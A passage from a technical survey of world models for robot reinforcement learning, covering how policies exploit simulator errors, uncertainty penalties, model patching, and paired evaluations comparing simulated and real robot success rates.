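Much larger models have the same problem. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. Their world model was a video generator trained on 16.5 hours of "play data", recordings in which the robot mostly explores rather than demonstrating a set task. A reward predictor trained on human-labelled frames scored the imagined episodes.

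Training exposed at least two flaws in this model. In one imagined episode, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed well away from the box, but the box slid towards it. The first flaw probably arose because a hand in that pose was usually holding a box in the recordings, so the model predicted a box there.

Amigo and colleagues used the faulty policy to repair the model:

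1. They ran the exploiting policy on the physical robot. The hand made the same movements, and the cameras recorded what the box really did.
2. They added these recordings to the play data.
3. They took the model trained on the original 16.5 hours, trained it further on everything collected so far, and gave it a new reward predictor.
4. They trained the policy in the corrected model and repeated the process.

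A policy that exploits the model is good at collecting data because it goes straight to the situations where the model's errors raise the score. A person exploring freely would have little reason to make a lifting pose next to a box without lifting anything.

The team ran seven rounds, each adding between 11 minutes and an hour of recordings. Together they added 4.4 hours, which increased the original data by about a quarter. The two known exploits disappeared in the corrected model, where the box no longer jumped into the hand or slid towards it, which is the clearest evidence that the patching helped. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 trials. A policy trained to imitate demonstrations managed 7 of 10, but a difference of one trial is too small to show which is better. The final success rate alone also doesn't show how much the patching contributed. The need for seven rounds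 suggests that removing one exploit often left others that the policy could learn.

### Penalizing uncertainty

Patching requires a robot and permission to let a faulty policy control it. An older approach tries to keep the policy away from the model's errors without new trials. It comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which training uses only a fixed set of recordings.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

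r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, u is an estimate of the model's error there, and λ is the weight on that estimate. Suppose yanking a drawer has r = 1 and u = 0.4 in the model, while pulling it gently has r = 0.7 and u = 0.05. With λ = 2, the penalized reward is 0.2 for the yank and 0.6 for the pull, so training favors the pull.

Yu and colleagues proved that if u is never less than the model's error, and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized return in the model cannot exceed its real return. Training would then raise a lower bound on real return, and strong optimization would be safe. But nobody knows how to compute such a u for a neural network. Instead, they trained several networks that each predict a range of outcomes, and used the widest range as the estimate. They acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees".

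They tested the penalty on 12 sets of recordings from simulated running and hopping robots, on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert. The penalty raised the score on 11 of the 12, and the average rose from 23.5 to 36.7. On the other set, which included expert hopping, it cut the score from 56 to 24, while imitating the recordings scored 112. Policies trained with the penalty could still go beyond the recorded behavior. Starting from recordings of a simulated cheetah that ran but had not been rewarded for jumping, training with the penalty produced a policy that scored about 4,000 points on a jumping task. Training without it produced one that scored about 3,000, and the best recorded episode scored 1,800.

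*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead ends the imagined episode and gives the policy a large negative reward if any two of four networks make predictions that differ by more than a set threshold. The networks were trained on the same recordings from different random starting points. Ending the episode this way resembles the dead end in Kearns and Singh's algorithm, but it uses disagreement between networks rather than a count of how often each action has been tried.

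Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies without this safeguard. On three of their four simulated robots, real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. With the safeguard, performance rose almost steadily, and the return in the model never greatly exceeded the real return. The method matched or beat earlier ones in most of their 20 test settings. But the method can't make up for poor recordings. A simulated four-legged robot earned about 3,700 points when the recordings came from a partly trained policy and about 1,000 when they came from random movement.

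*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents both methods as typical ways to train on a model learned from fixed data, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off imagined episodes much as MOReL does. Neither method needs real trials while the policy trains. But Yu and colleagues note that λ should be larger if u understates the true error and smaller if u overstates it, and a developer can only tell which is the case by comparing the model with reality.

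### A penalty that came with more collisions

A model's uncertainty can also be a poor guide to danger. Wang (2026) tested this in *Learning from World Feedback*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, using a simulated robot that crossed a 10-metre square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. At each step, a planner imagined 50 possible action sequences, each ten steps long, and chose the one with the lowest cost. The cost was mainly the distance left to the goal plus a risk term. Wang kept the world model and planner the same and compared four versions of the risk term, over 200 episodes for each setting. The first version used the uncertainty of the world model's predictions, the second used a small network trained on past collisions, the third used the predicted time before the robot came too close to something, and the fourth used the distance to the nearest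 obstacle measured by lidar, a laser range sensor.

| Weight on the risk term | Model uncertainty | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Lidar distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

*Share of episodes that ended in a collision.*

The rise from 26% to 34% is 16 extra collisions in 200 episodes. If the two sets of episodes were independent, that would be about 1.75 standard errors, so it could be chance. Wang used the same obstacle layouts for each setting, which makes the comparison more precise, but the paper's significance test compares the uncertainty penalty with the collision predictor. The 20-point gap between those two is much less likely to be chance. The penalty may not have caused the extra collisions, but it clearly failed to prevent them, and the alternatives did much better with the same world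 model.

Penalizing uncertainty failed here because uncertainty was almost unrelated to how close the robot was to an obstacle. The correlation was 0.11 overall and −0.06 near moving obstacles. A moving obstacle's path is easy to predict once the lidar has picked it up, so uncertainty is low even when the robot is about to hit it. Uncertainty was higher in open areas where the model had little data, so the penalty steered the robot away from them and into narrow but predictable gaps.

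In Wang's experiment, the planner's objective had no separate penalty for hitting an obstacle, so uncertainty was the only warning of a collision. But a model can correctly predict a collision with low uncertainty. In MOPO and MOReL, the ordinary reward still applies, and the uncertainty penalty only has to guard against errors in the model. Wang's experiment is therefore strong evidence that uncertainty can't replace a measure of danger, but weaker evidence that it fails to prevent model exploitation.

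Wang also limits the claim to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and a small change in movement can make the outcome suddenly much worse. Wang reports that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly where the whole state is visible and changes smoothly, as in many standard benchmarks. Many real tasks are closer to the arena than to those benchmarks. For example, a robot opening a drawer has a limited view, and being off by a centimetre can make it miss the handle.

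The better-performing signals also need data from the environment itself. The lidar versions use measured obstacle positions, and the collision predictor learned from about 50,000 labelled steps that had to include crashes, which is acceptable in a simulation.

### Why a model can be confident where it is wrong

Disagreement between networks can also miss errors that a policy could exploit. The networks start from different random values, but they learn from the same recordings and can all make the same wrong prediction.

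In the earlier example of the gripper that misses the drawer handle, four networks trained on the same recordings might all predict that the drawer opens by 29.8 to 30.1 centimetres. Their predictions differ by at most 0.3 centimetres, but the actual error is about 30 because the drawer stays shut. A penalty based on disagreement would barely reduce the reward for this hallucinated success. Disagreement is high when the training data are consistent with several different predictions, and here the data seem to support only one.

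A single network can also be overconfident about its own predictions. Amigo and colleagues measured this on 64 held-out recordings of the humanoid. They generated eight continuations of each recording with each model, then calculated the ratio of the variation among the continuations to their error relative to what really happened. A ratio near 1 would mean the two roughly matched. The large video model had a ratio of 0.67. A smaller model, which the team used to calculate how to adjust the policy, had a ratio of 0.28, so its predictions were much too similar given how wrong they were. Policies trained without the large model never succeeded at any of three tasks on a physical robot.

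Confident errors matter more as policies get stronger. The penalty lowers rewards only where the networks disagree, so it does not protect against false predictions on which they agree. A policy search that covers more possibilities is more likely to find one of these errors, and the penalized score would not reveal it. MOReL's stable training curves are good evidence that the safeguard works for policies like the ones Kidambi and colleagues trained, but it is unknown whether it would work for much more capable policies.

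### Shorter episodes and real starting frames

Another repair accepts that the model will make errors and gives them less time to build up. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, used it to train robot arms that follow written instructions. Their world model is a video generator with about 5 billion parameters, and a small classifier decides whether each imagined frame shows success. The method has four main safeguards:

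- **Anchoring.** Whenever the model generates the next few frames, it receives the first real frame of the episode along with the most recent ones. This keeps the scene from gradually changing as the model builds on its own output.
- **Later starts.** Some imagined episodes begin from a real frame close to a decisive moment, often one where the current policy failed. The model then doesn't have to imagine everything that led up to it.
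- **Stopping at success.** Training ignores whatever the model generates after the first imagined success, since hallucinations are common there.
- **Refreshing the model.** After a first stage of training, the team records the improved policy in the real environment and updates the world model once.

Jiang and colleagues tested WoVR on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, with the benchmark's own simulator standing in for the real world. WoVR raised the average success rate from 39.95% to 69.2%. Reinforcement learning directly in the benchmark reached 44.6% with the same number of real episodes, and an earlier world-model method without these safeguards reached 46.2%. The difference was clearest on the longest tasks, where the earlier method stayed at 13.7% and WoVR reached 35.8%.

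On a physical arm, the average success rate over two tasks rose from 61.7% to 91.7%. The arm put a banana on a plate in 28 of 30 trials, up from 14. It moved a piece of bread in 27 of 30, up from 23, a difference that could easily be chance.

The team also removed some of the safeguards one at a time, on a group of tasks where the original policy succeeded 61.5% of the time. The full method succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 78.2% without the later starts and 71.0% without the refresh. So fresh recordings contributed more than shorter episodes did, at least on these tasks. For anchoring, the team measured video quality instead of success. Over 512 frames, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images doubled when they left out the first frame.

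WoVR therefore needs real trials, although far fewer than training directly in reality would. Each LIBERO task group used 2,500 episodes, including 1,000 for the refresh. Each task on the physical arm used 150 recorded attempts and ten human demonstrations. The later starts also depend on recordings of where the current policy fails, which go out of date as the policy improves.

Shorter episodes should help against a stronger policy when the problem is small errors adding up, which fits the idea of a safe horizon. They help less when the simulator makes a large error in a single step. The box could still jump into the humanoid's hand during a short episode, and starting close to the grasp could make that exploit easier to find.

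### Correcting the model

Both the humanoid patching and WoVR's refresh correct the model with evidence from the latest policy. Collecting more ordinary data may achieve much less. In Wang's arena, increasing the number of recorded episodes from 25 to 400 cut the model's prediction error by 70% but had no measurable effect on the planner's performance. Wang explains that hidden factors distort the predictions for all candidate plans similarly, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A policy that exploits the model, by contrast, shows where an error has changed the ranking.

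Such corrections apply to exploits that training has already found. Further training, or a more capable policy, may find new ones, and the inevitability theorem gives no reason to expect that they will run out. The repair can keep working as the policy improves, but only if developers keep running real trials. Better dynamics also won't fix a faulty reward. In another of Amigo and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot had to push a cube to a goal. One training method produced a policy that kept approaching the cube and backing away, because each approach earned a small reward.

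Real trials aren't always an acceptable way to correct a world model, for example when a car with a faulty model would have to drive towards pedestrians. *RENEW* instead proposes showing people two short sequences predicted by the model and asking which is more physically realistic. The question has to be about realism because a person who is asked which attempt at a maze did better might choose the one that passed through a wall and arrived first.

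Each answer adjusts the world model directly. If ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sequence, the method treats the chance that a person prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓ_B − ℓ_A))

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a wall stopping a robot and 0.8 to the robot passing through it. The formula gives a 20% chance that a person finds the stop more realistic. If the person chooses the stop, training raises that figure by making the stop more probable relative to passing through. Since most predictions are already correct, RENEW concentrates its questions on situations where several copies of the model make different predictions.

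In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 answers to RENEW's questions raised the share of moves the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for the same number of answers about randomly chosen situations. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, RENEW's questions improved the model, while random ones made it worse. However, building a model from scratch in these small environments took about a million answers to reach an error comparable to training on 1,000 real moves.

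These tests show that the method can work under ideal conditions, with answers from a program that knew the true rules of each environment rather than from people. People would probably answer correctly about boxes that jump or robots that walk through walls, but would struggle when a gripper misses a handle by a few millimetres. The tests measured prediction accuracy, but not whether a policy trained in the repaired model could still exploit it. At 97.2% accuracy, the model still gets about one move in 36 wrong, and one wrongly predicted gap in a wall is enough for a policy to take a false shortcut.

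RENEW needs no robot trials but relies on a judge who can recognize the error. A stronger policy could find errors too subtle for people to see, or errors on which all copies of the model agree. RENEW would rarely refer the second kind to the judge. Running the policy on a real robot can expose both kinds if the trial is safe and someone can see what happened.

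## Measuring the gap between a simulator and reality

To find out how well a simulator matches reality, researchers run a *paired evaluation*, in which they test several policies in the simulator and on a real robot, with the same starting scenes and instructions, and compare the results. Developers mostly want this comparison so that they can later choose between finished policies in the simulator, without tying up a robot. Real trials are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. Training new policies in a simulator is harder than choosing between finished ones, so a simulator that is good enough for choosing may not be good enough for training.

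### Three measures of agreement

Suppose three policies for opening a drawer have the following success rates.

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The *mean absolute error* is the average size of the difference between the two columns. Here it is (0.4 + 0 + 0.1)/3, or about 17 percentage points.

The *Pearson correlation*, written r, measures how closely the pairs of numbers follow a straight line. If Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, Sᵢ is its predicted rate, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages, then

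r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 means there is no linear relationship, and −1 means the points lie exactly on a falling line. In the example, the numerator is 0.09 and the denominator is about 0.125, so r is about 0.72.

The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, measures how costly the simulator's ranking mistakes are:

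MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[(Sᵢ < Sⱼ) ≠ (Rᵢ < Rⱼ)]

The last factor is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest real difference in success among the pairs the simulator misorders, then averages these values over the N policies. The simulator in the example swaps A and B, whose real success rates differ by 0.3, but ranks C correctly against both. The MMRV is therefore (0.3 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.2, whereas a perfect ranking would give 0.

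Despite the correlation of 0.72, a developer relying on this simulator would choose B over A and lose 30 points of real success.

Each measure misses something. If the simulator had predicted 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15, half of each real rate, the correlation would be 1 and the MMRV 0, both perfect scores, but the mean absolute error would be 30 percentage points. A developer could use that simulator to pick the right policy, but not to judge whether the policy was reliable enough to use.

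The correlation also depends on which policies the researchers include. A high value is much easier to get with policies that range from hopeless to excellent than with policies that all succeed 80% to 90% of the time. And the real success rates are estimates. With 20 trials per policy, the standard error can be as large as 11 percentage points, so even a perfect simulator would usually fall short of r = 1.

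### Google DeepMind's Veo study

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, December 2025) reports a paired evaluation with over 1,600 real trials. The team further trained Veo 2, Google's text-to-video model, on robot recordings. The resulting world model takes an image of the scene and a sequence of future arm poses, and generates what the robot's four cameras, two of them on its wrists, would see. It generates all four views together so that they stay consistent.

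The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed tabletop robot, using five tasks such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They varied the objects, their positions and the wording of the instructions, including typos and a change of language, which gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated episode began with real camera images and ran for 8 seconds, with the policy responding to the generated images. People then marked each generated video as a success or a failure.

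The world model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose roughly in line with the real ones, but they were too low. The model was therefore useful for comparing policies, but not for estimating how often any of them would work. Choromanski and colleagues report that it still has trouble simulating contact, particularly with small objects. In one generated video, an object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

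The team also tested scenes unlike those in the training data. An image-editing model altered the first camera image by adding a colored cloth, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. The team then built the same scenes physically. For the strongest policy, the world model correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance the least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most. The MMRV across these conditions was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86, though a correlation over so few conditions is weak evidence. The videos also suggested why unfamiliar objects caused failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana, which was in its training data.

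A simulator can also reveal dangerous behavior without endangering anyone. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The robot did the same things when the team recreated the scenes with real props. These real-world tests confirm hazards that the simulator found, but they don't measure how many it missed.

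People scored the generated videos, so the study tested whether a world model can replace the robot, not whether anything can replace the human judge. Anyone can see whether the grapes are in the box, so the study provides no evidence about results that people can't judge.

Ma and colleagues trained a model that reads images and text to rate generated robot videos on a four-point scale. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave the same rating as people 87.8% of the time and was within one point 99.2% of the time. Automating the scoring this way saves a lot of labor, but the model learned from human ratings, so it will tend to miss what the raters missed.

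Paired evaluation also requires someone to know whether the real trial succeeded, so it can't measure the reality gap for damage that nobody can detect in reality. In the earlier example of the drawer with a hidden cracked runner, the generated and real videos would both show an open drawer, and the trial would count as agreement.

### Do other video models match reality?

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported a much worse result for a different video model in the same month. They tested four general-purpose robot policies in six real environments, with 20 trials per policy in each, and scored each attempt's progress from 0 to 1. They also ran the policies in Ctrl-World, an open-source video model, and had people score the videos. Ctrl-World often hallucinated when the robot touched an object, which made the videos hard to score. It ranked the policies badly, with an MMRV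 of 0.22, slightly worse than in the drawer example.

Jain and colleagues had much better results with their own simulator. Its correlation with reality averaged 0.9, and the lowest value in any of the six environments was 0.81. But a conventional physics engine calculates how things move, and learned methods only reconstruct what the room and objects look like from a few minutes of video. The result supports combining hand-written physics with learned appearance, but it provides little evidence about learned dynamics.

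Hand-written physics doesn't guarantee that a simulator will predict real performance either. Jain and colleagues also tried LIBERO, the benchmark of simulated household tasks that WoVR used. After further training on its tasks, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on the benchmark, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

Several newer world models have done better than Ctrl-World in that test. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested 18 policies, each in 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones, and found a correlation of 0.88. With 18 policies, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.95. Yin and colleagues varied the number and quality of the demonstrations used to train the policies, so success rates differed widely, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

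GigaWorld-1 comes from a larger comparison of seven video models. Ma and colleagues collected 324,000 generated video segments, mostly to study which features of a world model matter. These make up roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete episodes of 20 to 30 segments each. On four tasks, including folding paper boxes and pouring fries, they compared success rates in the generated videos with those on real robots. Rival models often overestimated success, while GigaWorld-1's predictions were closer to the real rates.

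The project's headline figure, a 14.9% improvement over a strong general-purpose video model, is the gain in an average of six automatic scores for video quality and motion. One of those scores, which compares text descriptions of the generated and real videos, correlated at only 0.11 with human ratings of whether the world model got the outcome right.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent of these studies, reports the highest agreement with real robots. It evaluated six policies, each on the same 90 robot sessions, and used GPT-5 to judge success from the generated videos. The correlation with real success was 0.983 and the MMRV was 0.002. With only six policies, the 95% interval for the correlation extends down to about 0.85, which would still be a strong result.

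Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, report a similar correlation, 0.964, but with another simulator rather than with reality. They ran four policies on three tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots, and tested whether DreamTrue predicted the same outcomes. Some of DreamTrue's training data also came from RoboTwin. DreamTrue's mean absolute error was 7.1 points, against 12.9 for Ctrl-World on the same episodes. This is good evidence that DreamTrue imitates RoboTwin better than Ctrl-World does. But if RoboTwin simulates a slipping block incorrectly, DreamTrue would score better on this comparison by reproducing the error.

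These studies also differ in how they choose the robot's actions. In most of them, the policy responds to the generated images, as it would during training in imagination. Tu and colleagues and Li and colleagues instead gave the world model the complete sequence of actions recorded in the original run, which is an easier test. The policy never sees the generated images, so small errors in them can't lead it to choose worse actions, and it can't exploit the world model. The recorded actions may also contain clues about the outcome, since a robot that drops an object will often reach for it again.

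| Study | World model | Compared with | Source of actions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Veo | Real robot | Policy responds to generated images | Accurate ranking, success too low |
| Jain and colleagues | Ctrl-World | Real robot | Policy responds to generated images | MMRV 0.22 |
| Yin and colleagues | PlayWorld | Real robot | Policy responds to generated images | r = 0.88 |
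| Ma and colleagues | GigaWorld-1 | Real robot | Policy responds to generated images | Closer to real success than rival models |
| Tu and colleagues | HF-WM | Real robot | Recorded actions | r = 0.983, MMRV 0.002 |
| Li and colleagues | DreamTrue | RoboTwin simulator | Recorded actions | r = 0.964 |

The studies used different policies and tasks, so the table isn't a valid ranking of the world models. But it suggests that Ctrl-World's poor result in PolaRiS came from a weakness of that model in those scenes, not of learned simulators in general.

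### Where hallucinated success comes from

A world model that overestimates success usually does so because it has seen too few failures. Most robot recordings come from people demonstrating how to do a task properly. Suppose 980 of 1,000 recorded grasps lift the object. If the model can't tell from the image whether the fingers are around the object, it will predict a lift about 98% of the time. That rate is about right for a skilled human operator but far too high for a policy that misses half its grasps.

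Yin and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the training data. An AI model proposes a task based on what is on the table, such as pushing an object forward, and a robot policy attempts it. They vary the wording of the instructions, which makes the policy's behavior less predictable and produces more slips, collisions and missed grasps. The system can run for eight hours without supervision, including overnight.

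They then compared a world model trained on six hours of this "play" with one trained on six hours of human demonstrations. The two predicted successful attempts about equally well, scoring 0.082 for play and 0.084 for demonstrations on a standard measure of visual difference, where lower is better. The model trained on demonstrations predicted failures less accurately. On missed grasps it scored 0.080, compared with 0.066 for the model trained on play. Hallucinated success was the most common error among the models trained on human-collected data.

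Li and colleagues wanted a similar improvement without collecting new robot data. They took recordings of successful attempts and shifted the end point of the arm's movement, so that the gripper might miss. No real video exists of what would have happened next, but some errors are obvious without one, such as an object rising into the air after the gripper has missed it. People labeled such defects in tens of thousands of generated videos. The team trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the world model to avoid the defects.

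This cut the share of videos with an implausible interaction from 48% to 6% on 160 altered movements. Three people judged each video without knowing which model had produced it, so the result doesn't rely on the reward model's own scores. Tu and colleagues also trained on altered actions, using one automatic score for following the action and another for physical plausibility.

This kind of training removes impossible outcomes more reliably than incorrect ones. If a gripper closes on the edge of a cup, the cup might lift or slip, and a video of either outcome would look plausible. A rater who hasn't seen the real attempt can't tell which is right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reward interactions that look plausible but are physically wrong, especially when something blocks the camera's view.

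Correlation can miss hallucinated success completely. Suppose a world model shows half of every policy's failures as successes. The three drawer policies, with real success rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, would then have predicted rates of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65. The predicted rates rise linearly with the real ones, so r is 1, and they keep the policies in the correct order, so the MMRV is 0. A developer could safely use this simulator to choose between the three, but a policy trained in it could learn to fail in the ways that the model shows as success.

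### When better predictions don't make a better simulator

The evidence suggests that picking the world model that best predicts recorded video is often a poor substitute for running robot trials.

Before it was trained on altered movements, DreamTrue reproduced recorded videos more accurately than another model, GE-Sim 2.0, scoring 22.7 decibels against 19.9 on pixel-level accuracy. But when the movements were altered, 48% of DreamTrue's videos had an implausible interaction, compared with 7.5% of GE-Sim 2.0's. The recordings contained mostly successful attempts, so a model could match them closely without being able to simulate a missed grasp correctly.

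Yin and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a third kind of data, in which people moved objects freely by remote control. A model trained on this free play predicted every category of failure more accurately than one trained on demonstrations. But it was the worst at predicting how well policies would perform, and its videos were often blurry. Yin and colleagues suggest that the human play was diverse in ways that didn't match what the policies did.

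Some measures of video quality are misleading. Ma and colleagues found that models with steadier backgrounds tended to get the outcome of an episode wrong more often, with a correlation of −0.45 between background steadiness and human ratings. This happens because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background but is useless for evaluating a robot. Scores for how well objects kept their identity were much more informative, with a correlation of 0.88.

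The length of the test also matters. Over the first 8 seconds, the video model SVD was slightly more accurate than another, Cosmos 2.5, at 14.1 decibels against 13.7. By the last 8 seconds of a 40-second episode, SVD fell to 6.9 decibels, while Cosmos was still at 12.8. A model that does well over 8 seconds, the length of the Veo episodes, could therefore be a poor choice for a longer task.

A common shortcut for testing policies directly, comparing their actions with recordings, has the same problem. Jain and colleagues calculated each policy's *mean squared error*, the average squared difference between the actions it chose and the recorded ones, and found it a poor guide to real performance. Small differences in action can decide whether a grasp works, while large ones may just reflect another good way of doing the task. This result concerns errors in a policy's actions, not in a world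 model's predictions.

A less faithful model can even be better for training, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment with added noise. Yin and colleagues found that randomness in the world model's predictions helped policies cope with unfamiliar starting positions. They also saw policies exploit false predictions in training and still work well on the real robot. They suggest that some false predictions occur in situations that never arise in reality, so what the policy learned from them has little effect.

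As the theory suggests, an error matters when it changes which policy looks better, and standard measures of video accuracy don't show whether it does.

### Does the agreement survive training?

The correlations above come from policies that had not been trained to succeed in the world model under test. Most had been trained on recordings of real robots. Their weaknesses were not particularly related to the world model's own, so the model's errors could partly cancel out.

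Across 240 episodes, DreamTrue showed 12 failures as successes and 11 successes as failures. These errors nearly cancelled out, so its predicted success rate was only 0.4 percentage points too high even though it got 23 episodes wrong. Training a policy inside DreamTrue would not necessarily preserve that balance, because it would reinforce whatever led to the false successes and discourage whatever led to the false failures. The overestimate could grow well beyond 0.4 points without any change to the world model.

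Yin and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained policies inside their world models. Training in PlayWorld improved success on the real robot by up to 65%, but with prolonged training, policies could start to specialize in the model's errors. Their success then kept rising in the model while falling on the real robot. They describe this effect qualitatively and recommend early stopping based on real trials. In the model trained on demonstrations, policies exploited unrecognized failures and success on the real robot declined. So even when a world model agrees well with reality across 18 policies, a policy that trains in it for too long can get worse on the real robot.

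In the Doom experiment, the correlation between the score in the model and the score in the game was about −0.91 across only five controllers. Each controller trained at a different noise setting, so the result isn't a clean measurement of a single simulator, but it does show that higher scores in the model can go with lower scores in the game after optimization.

A direct test would measure agreement repeatedly while a policy trains:

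1. Fit a world model and stop updating it. Check its agreement with reality in the usual way, on policies trained elsewhere.
2. Train a new policy inside the model, well past the point where its predicted success levels off, and save copies along the way.
3. Run every copy in the model and on the real robot from the same starting scenes. The people scoring the trials should not know which copy they are watching.
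4. Do the same with policies that reach similar real success through training on real data. If the gap widens only for the policies trained in the model, then exploitation is the likely cause, and not simply that better policies attempt harder things.
5. Repeat the experiment with larger policies and more training.

Suppose four successive copies have predicted success rates of 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, while their real rates are 0.50, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.40. The simulator looks accurate on the first two copies. Across all four, however, the correlation is about −0.27, and the last copy has a lower real success rate than the first. A paired evaluation run only before training would have missed this.

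The test is feasible because ten copies with 100 real trials each would take 1,000 trials, fewer than the Veo study used. Kidambi and colleagues did something close to it when they tracked modeled and actual returns throughout training, although they used a conventional physics simulator in place of the real world. On physical robots, the most useful results would be how much training it takes before real success starts to fall, and whether that happens sooner for more capable policies. If it does, a simulator that was safe for training one generation of policies might not be safe for the next.

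## Policies trained in simulation that outperform people

Some systems trained in simulation have beaten the best people in the world, while others have only beaten policies that imitate people. What each success shows depends on where the simulator's dynamics came from and how the designers judged whether an attempt succeeded. In board games and formal mathematics, fixed rules determine both. Drone-racing systems have trained with hand-written physics corrected with flight data. Other projects have learned the dynamics from recordings, and their results so far are more modest.

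### Games and proofs with exact rules

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) describes AlphaZero, a program that was given the rules of each game but no human games to learn from. AlphaZero played against itself, using the rules to look ahead from each position. Its neural network was trained to predict the moves favored by this search and the final result of the game. Chess programs had already been beating world champions for years. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

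AlphaZero's designers could not have found its moves, and often could not have said which ones were good, but they could check who won. There was also no reality gap, because a simulated game of chess follows the same rules as a real one. AlphaZero therefore shows that training can produce a policy far better than its designers when the dynamics and the score are both exact. It is not evidence about learned world models, and each trained network could play only one game.

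Formal mathematics is just as exact and covers a much wider range of problems. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In the terms used for the drawer robot, the state is the list of statements still to be proved, an action is one proof step, and Lean's rules determine which statements remain. Suppose an AI system writes a formal proof of a conjecture that mathematicians have long failed to settle, and Lean accepts it.

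The system's designers could not have found the proof themselves, but anyone with a computer can check it in Lean. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the conjecture, which is much easier than following the proof. A proof also has to pass only once, whereas a robot that succeeds once may fail on the next try. Lean would check the proof just as reliably if it had come from somewhere else, so a success of this kind is better evidence for exact checkers than for training in simulation.

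### MuZero: a learned model and a real score

*Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) describes MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which learned the dynamics of its games but was still trained on exact scores. DeepMind had the rules of these games but did not let the program use them to look ahead. Instead, MuZero learned to turn a position into a list of numbers and to predict how those numbers would change after each move. The numbers only had to support good predictions of rewards, the final result and which moves the search would favor, so they didn't have to describe the board.

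MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. It looked ahead in its learned model but played its chosen moves in the real game, whose rules decided what happened and who won, so it did not train in imagination in the sense used here. If a model error made a bad move look good, MuZero tended to lose, and that loss became training data. The humanoid and WoVR projects made the same kind of correction with real trials, but a computer can easily play millions of games.

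One of MuZero's experiments bears directly on strong optimization. During training, each search in Go took about a tenth of a second. The researchers then let the trained program search up to 100 times longer, which gave it more chances to find flaws in its model. It kept getting stronger, about as fast as a version that searched with the true rules. In Atari, longer searches helped much less, and the gains soon levelled off, possibly because the model was less accurate there. So a learned model can withstand a great deal of optimization if training keeps testing its predictions against reality. However, these games have exact scores, and few physical tasks allow nearly as many real trials.

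### Swift: engineered physics with learned corrections

In drone racing, pilots fly drones through a series of gates, sometimes at over 100 kilometres per hour, while wearing headsets that show the view from the drone's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) presented Swift, an autonomous drone that raced against three human champions. Its simulator used equations for the propellers, motors, battery and air resistance. The reward, also hand-written, mainly gave points for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view, and deducted points for a crash.

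A policy trained only in this simulator flew the real drone poorly because the simulated drone didn't move quite like the real one, and because the real drone's estimate of its own position drifted at high speed. The team corrected for both problems.

1. **Train a first policy in simulation.** One hundred simulated drones practised in parallel for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.
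2. **Fly the real drone.** The first policy flew three runs, about 50 seconds in all. External motion-capture cameras told it exactly where it was.
3. **Measure the errors.** The team compared the drone's own position estimates with the motion-capture data, and the simulator's predicted accelerations with the real ones.
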